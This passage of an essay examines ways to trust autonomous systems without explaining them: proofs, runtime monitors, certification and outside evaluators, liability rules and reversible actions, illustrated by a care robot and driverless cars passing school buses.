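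Suppose the engineer tries to prove only that the car can always stop before it hits the vehicle ahead. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at the same speed and never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least 12 metres before it stops, so a gap of 11 metres is enough. A computer can check that the car always keeps this gap. But if the vehicle ahead is a lorry that hits a bridge pillar and stops dead, the car needs the full 23 metres. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this crash because it assumes a limit on how quickly the vehicle ahead can slow down.

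A system can also meet its specification and still behave dangerously. It is sensible to require that a car not hold up a bus, but a car proved to follow that rule might still drive past a stopped school bus. The engineer would need a second rule for school buses and a third to set which takes priority. Someone has to notice each conflict before a proof can cover it.

Learned components, such as a car's camera software, are also hard to prove correct, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. An engineer could prove that the car brakes whenever the software reports a pedestrian, but not that the software reports every pedestrian. Similarly, an engineer can easily prove that a simple controller unlocks a door whenever the smoke alarm sounds, but only experience can show whether the alarm sounds in every fire.

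Engineers can still use a small program they have proved correct to limit what a larger, unproved one may do. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes machines that check their own behaviour against set constraints while they run and adjust it to stay within them. A care robot could let a learned network decide whether a resident may go out for an evening walk, and have a simple controller unlock the door when the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm and lock worked, the door would be guaranteed to unlock in a fire, though the network's decisions about walks would still carry no guarantee.

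### Certificates and outside evaluators

The daughter is unlikely to read a proof, so she will probably depend on someone else's word that the robot has passed its checks. Buyers already do this with most complicated products. Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that security certification schemes exist because no purchaser can understand such a product alone.

Aviation certification has a good reputation, but Lyons and colleagues point out that certifiers of civil aircraft depend heavily on the human pilot to deal with situations nobody tested. They also cite a 2014 report from the US National Research Council, which called certification "necessary but not sufficient" for people to trust aircraft systems that adapt. Many autonomous systems have no equivalent of a pilot. When a woman is alone with a care robot, for example, no trained operator is there to step in,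 so a certifier would have to demand more of the robot than of a machine that has one.

A certificate may also refer to software that the manufacturer has since replaced. Dykstra therefore asks that, beyond certification, people who rely on a system they only partly understand know the scope and assumptions of the claim, be able to inspect the evidence, and know who is responsible. The supplier should also state what remains unknown, keep the evidence up to date, and allow people to intervene.

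Dykstra also proposes measuring *invalidation latency*, roughly how long a claim stands after the evidence for it stops holding. For a sense of scale, the company in the school-bus case decided on a fix on 30 October 2025, 38 days after the first known violation on 22 September. During those weeks, passengers had no way of knowing that the cars were no longer handling school buses properly.

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their systems from within. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the evaluator METR had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

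Giving an evaluator an employee's access is better than relying on a certificate based on documents the company has chosen. The evaluator can notice problems nobody had asked about and see what a system does inside the company before customers use it. However, METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines, whereas a bank examiner acts for a regulator with legal powers. Even narrow redactions can also remove the evidence a reader most needs.

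Ordinary users benefit indirectly from METR's reports, which cover Anthropic's models and how the company manages their risks. If a manufacturer builds one of those models into a care robot, the daughter learns something about the model from the reports, but nothing about the robot's lock, its sensors or the instructions the manufacturer wrote. She would need a second, independent evaluator for the robot.

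### Compensation without a cause

Liability rules determine who pays when a system causes harm. As Dykstra puts it, an AI agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the people around it have arranged for someone to be.

When nobody can say why the harm occurred, whether legal recourse can work depends on what the victim has to show. Under a negligence rule, she must usually show that someone was careless, which is hard if even the engineers cannot say what went wrong. Under a product-defect rule, she must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. Under a no-fault scheme such as New Zealand's, she must show only that she had an accident and what losses it caused.

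Courts can also shift the burden of proof. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This shifts some of the burden of a learned system's opacity from the victim to the manufacturer, who is better able to address it.

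People can establish what an autonomous system did without knowing why it did it. A school bus camera can show that a driverless car passed while the red lights were flashing. This is enough for a fine, even if nobody knows the software had calculated that the car was in the way. Insurers can often settle a collision from video and speed records without knowing what either driver was thinking. A manufacturer that wants its customers to have recourse should therefore make sure the machine keeps reliable records of events, even if it cannot record reasons.

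When an applicant objects to a program's refusal of a loan, the lender can give him a remedy without establishing why the program refused it. A person can decide the application again from the beginning and give reasons that the applicant can dispute. This is slower and more expensive than an automatic decision, and it doesn't reveal whether the program is treating other applicants unfairly.

Accidents are harder to prevent when the cause of earlier ones is unknown. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the school-bus incidents in Austin to determine their probable cause and recommend how to prevent more. The company had already explained its first fault and changed the software accordingly, but violations continued. The explanation may have been incomplete, or the later violations may have had another cause. Parents in Austin could get the company fined in either case,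 but they would rather have the cars stop for school buses.

Compensation alone does not make a machine safe. Suppose a fault injures one user per year for every 10,000 robots, and each injury costs the manufacturer €50,000, or €5 per robot per year. If correcting the fault costs €8 per robot per year, a manufacturer that cares only about money will pay the compensation and leave the fault in place. Higher damages, or a regulator who can order a recall, would change that calculation. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as a death, and other harms are too small to sue over, such as an evening spent behind a locked door.

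### Actions that people can undo

An easier way to protect users is to let them reverse what an agent did. An agent that tidies a user's files can move unwanted ones to a folder and delete them after 30 days. If it wrongly discards 100 of 10,000 files, the user can recover the ones she wants within that time. She doesn't need to know why the agent chose them, and it doesn't have to be especially reliable.

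Undoing an action works only if the user notices the mistake in time. Someone who opens her tax records once a year will discover a deletion too late to reverse it. Undo also fails for actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or changing lanes. A designer can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding an email as a draft for ten minutes, but a delay long enough for the user to catch every mistake would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

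The care robot example shows that the safer action is not always the reversible one. A locked door is easy to reverse if there is a key on a hook and the woman remembers it, while her getting lost in the dark is hard to undo. That is a reason to lock the door when the robot is unsure. But it holds only if someone can open the door at any moment, and in a fire there may not be much time.

### What reaches the user

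Tests, proofs and legal recourse differ in whether the user ever sees the evidence, whether that evidence still applies in new situations, and whether each method identifies someone who must answer for a failure.

| Substitute | Does the evidence reach the user? | Does it cover new situations? | Does it show who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Yes, if the operator publishes miles as well as crashes | Only if they resemble the old ones | No |
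| Proof | Usually through an expert | Yes, within the specification and its assumptions | No |
| Certificate or outside evaluation | As a label or a report | Only as far as the evaluator looked | It names who checked, not who pays |
| Liability | Yes, if the terms are clear beforehand | Yes, if the rule does not depend on the cause | Yes |
| Undo | Yes, since she can try it herself | Yes, if she notices in time | No |

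Unlike tests and proofs, legal liability settles who must answer for an accident, but it gives weaker evidence of how the machine will behave. A manufacturer's willingness to accept liability is some evidence that the machine is safe, since a company that expected frequent accidents would be reluctant to pay for them all. But the company may have good insurance, or be too small to pay.

The daughter could reasonably want a combination of published test results for the robot's current software, a controller proved to unlock the door when the smoke alarm sounds, a manufacturer that pays for injuries whatever the cause, and a key on the hook. With these she would have good reason to leave her mother with the robot on most evenings, even if nobody could explain how it recognises that her mother is about to go out.

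A specification can also serve as an explanation. An engineer can prove that "the door unlocks whenever the smoke alarm sounds", and the same sentence is a short, faithful explanation of part of what the robot does. The daughter can understand it, see that the unlocking depends on the alarm, and change the alarm's battery.
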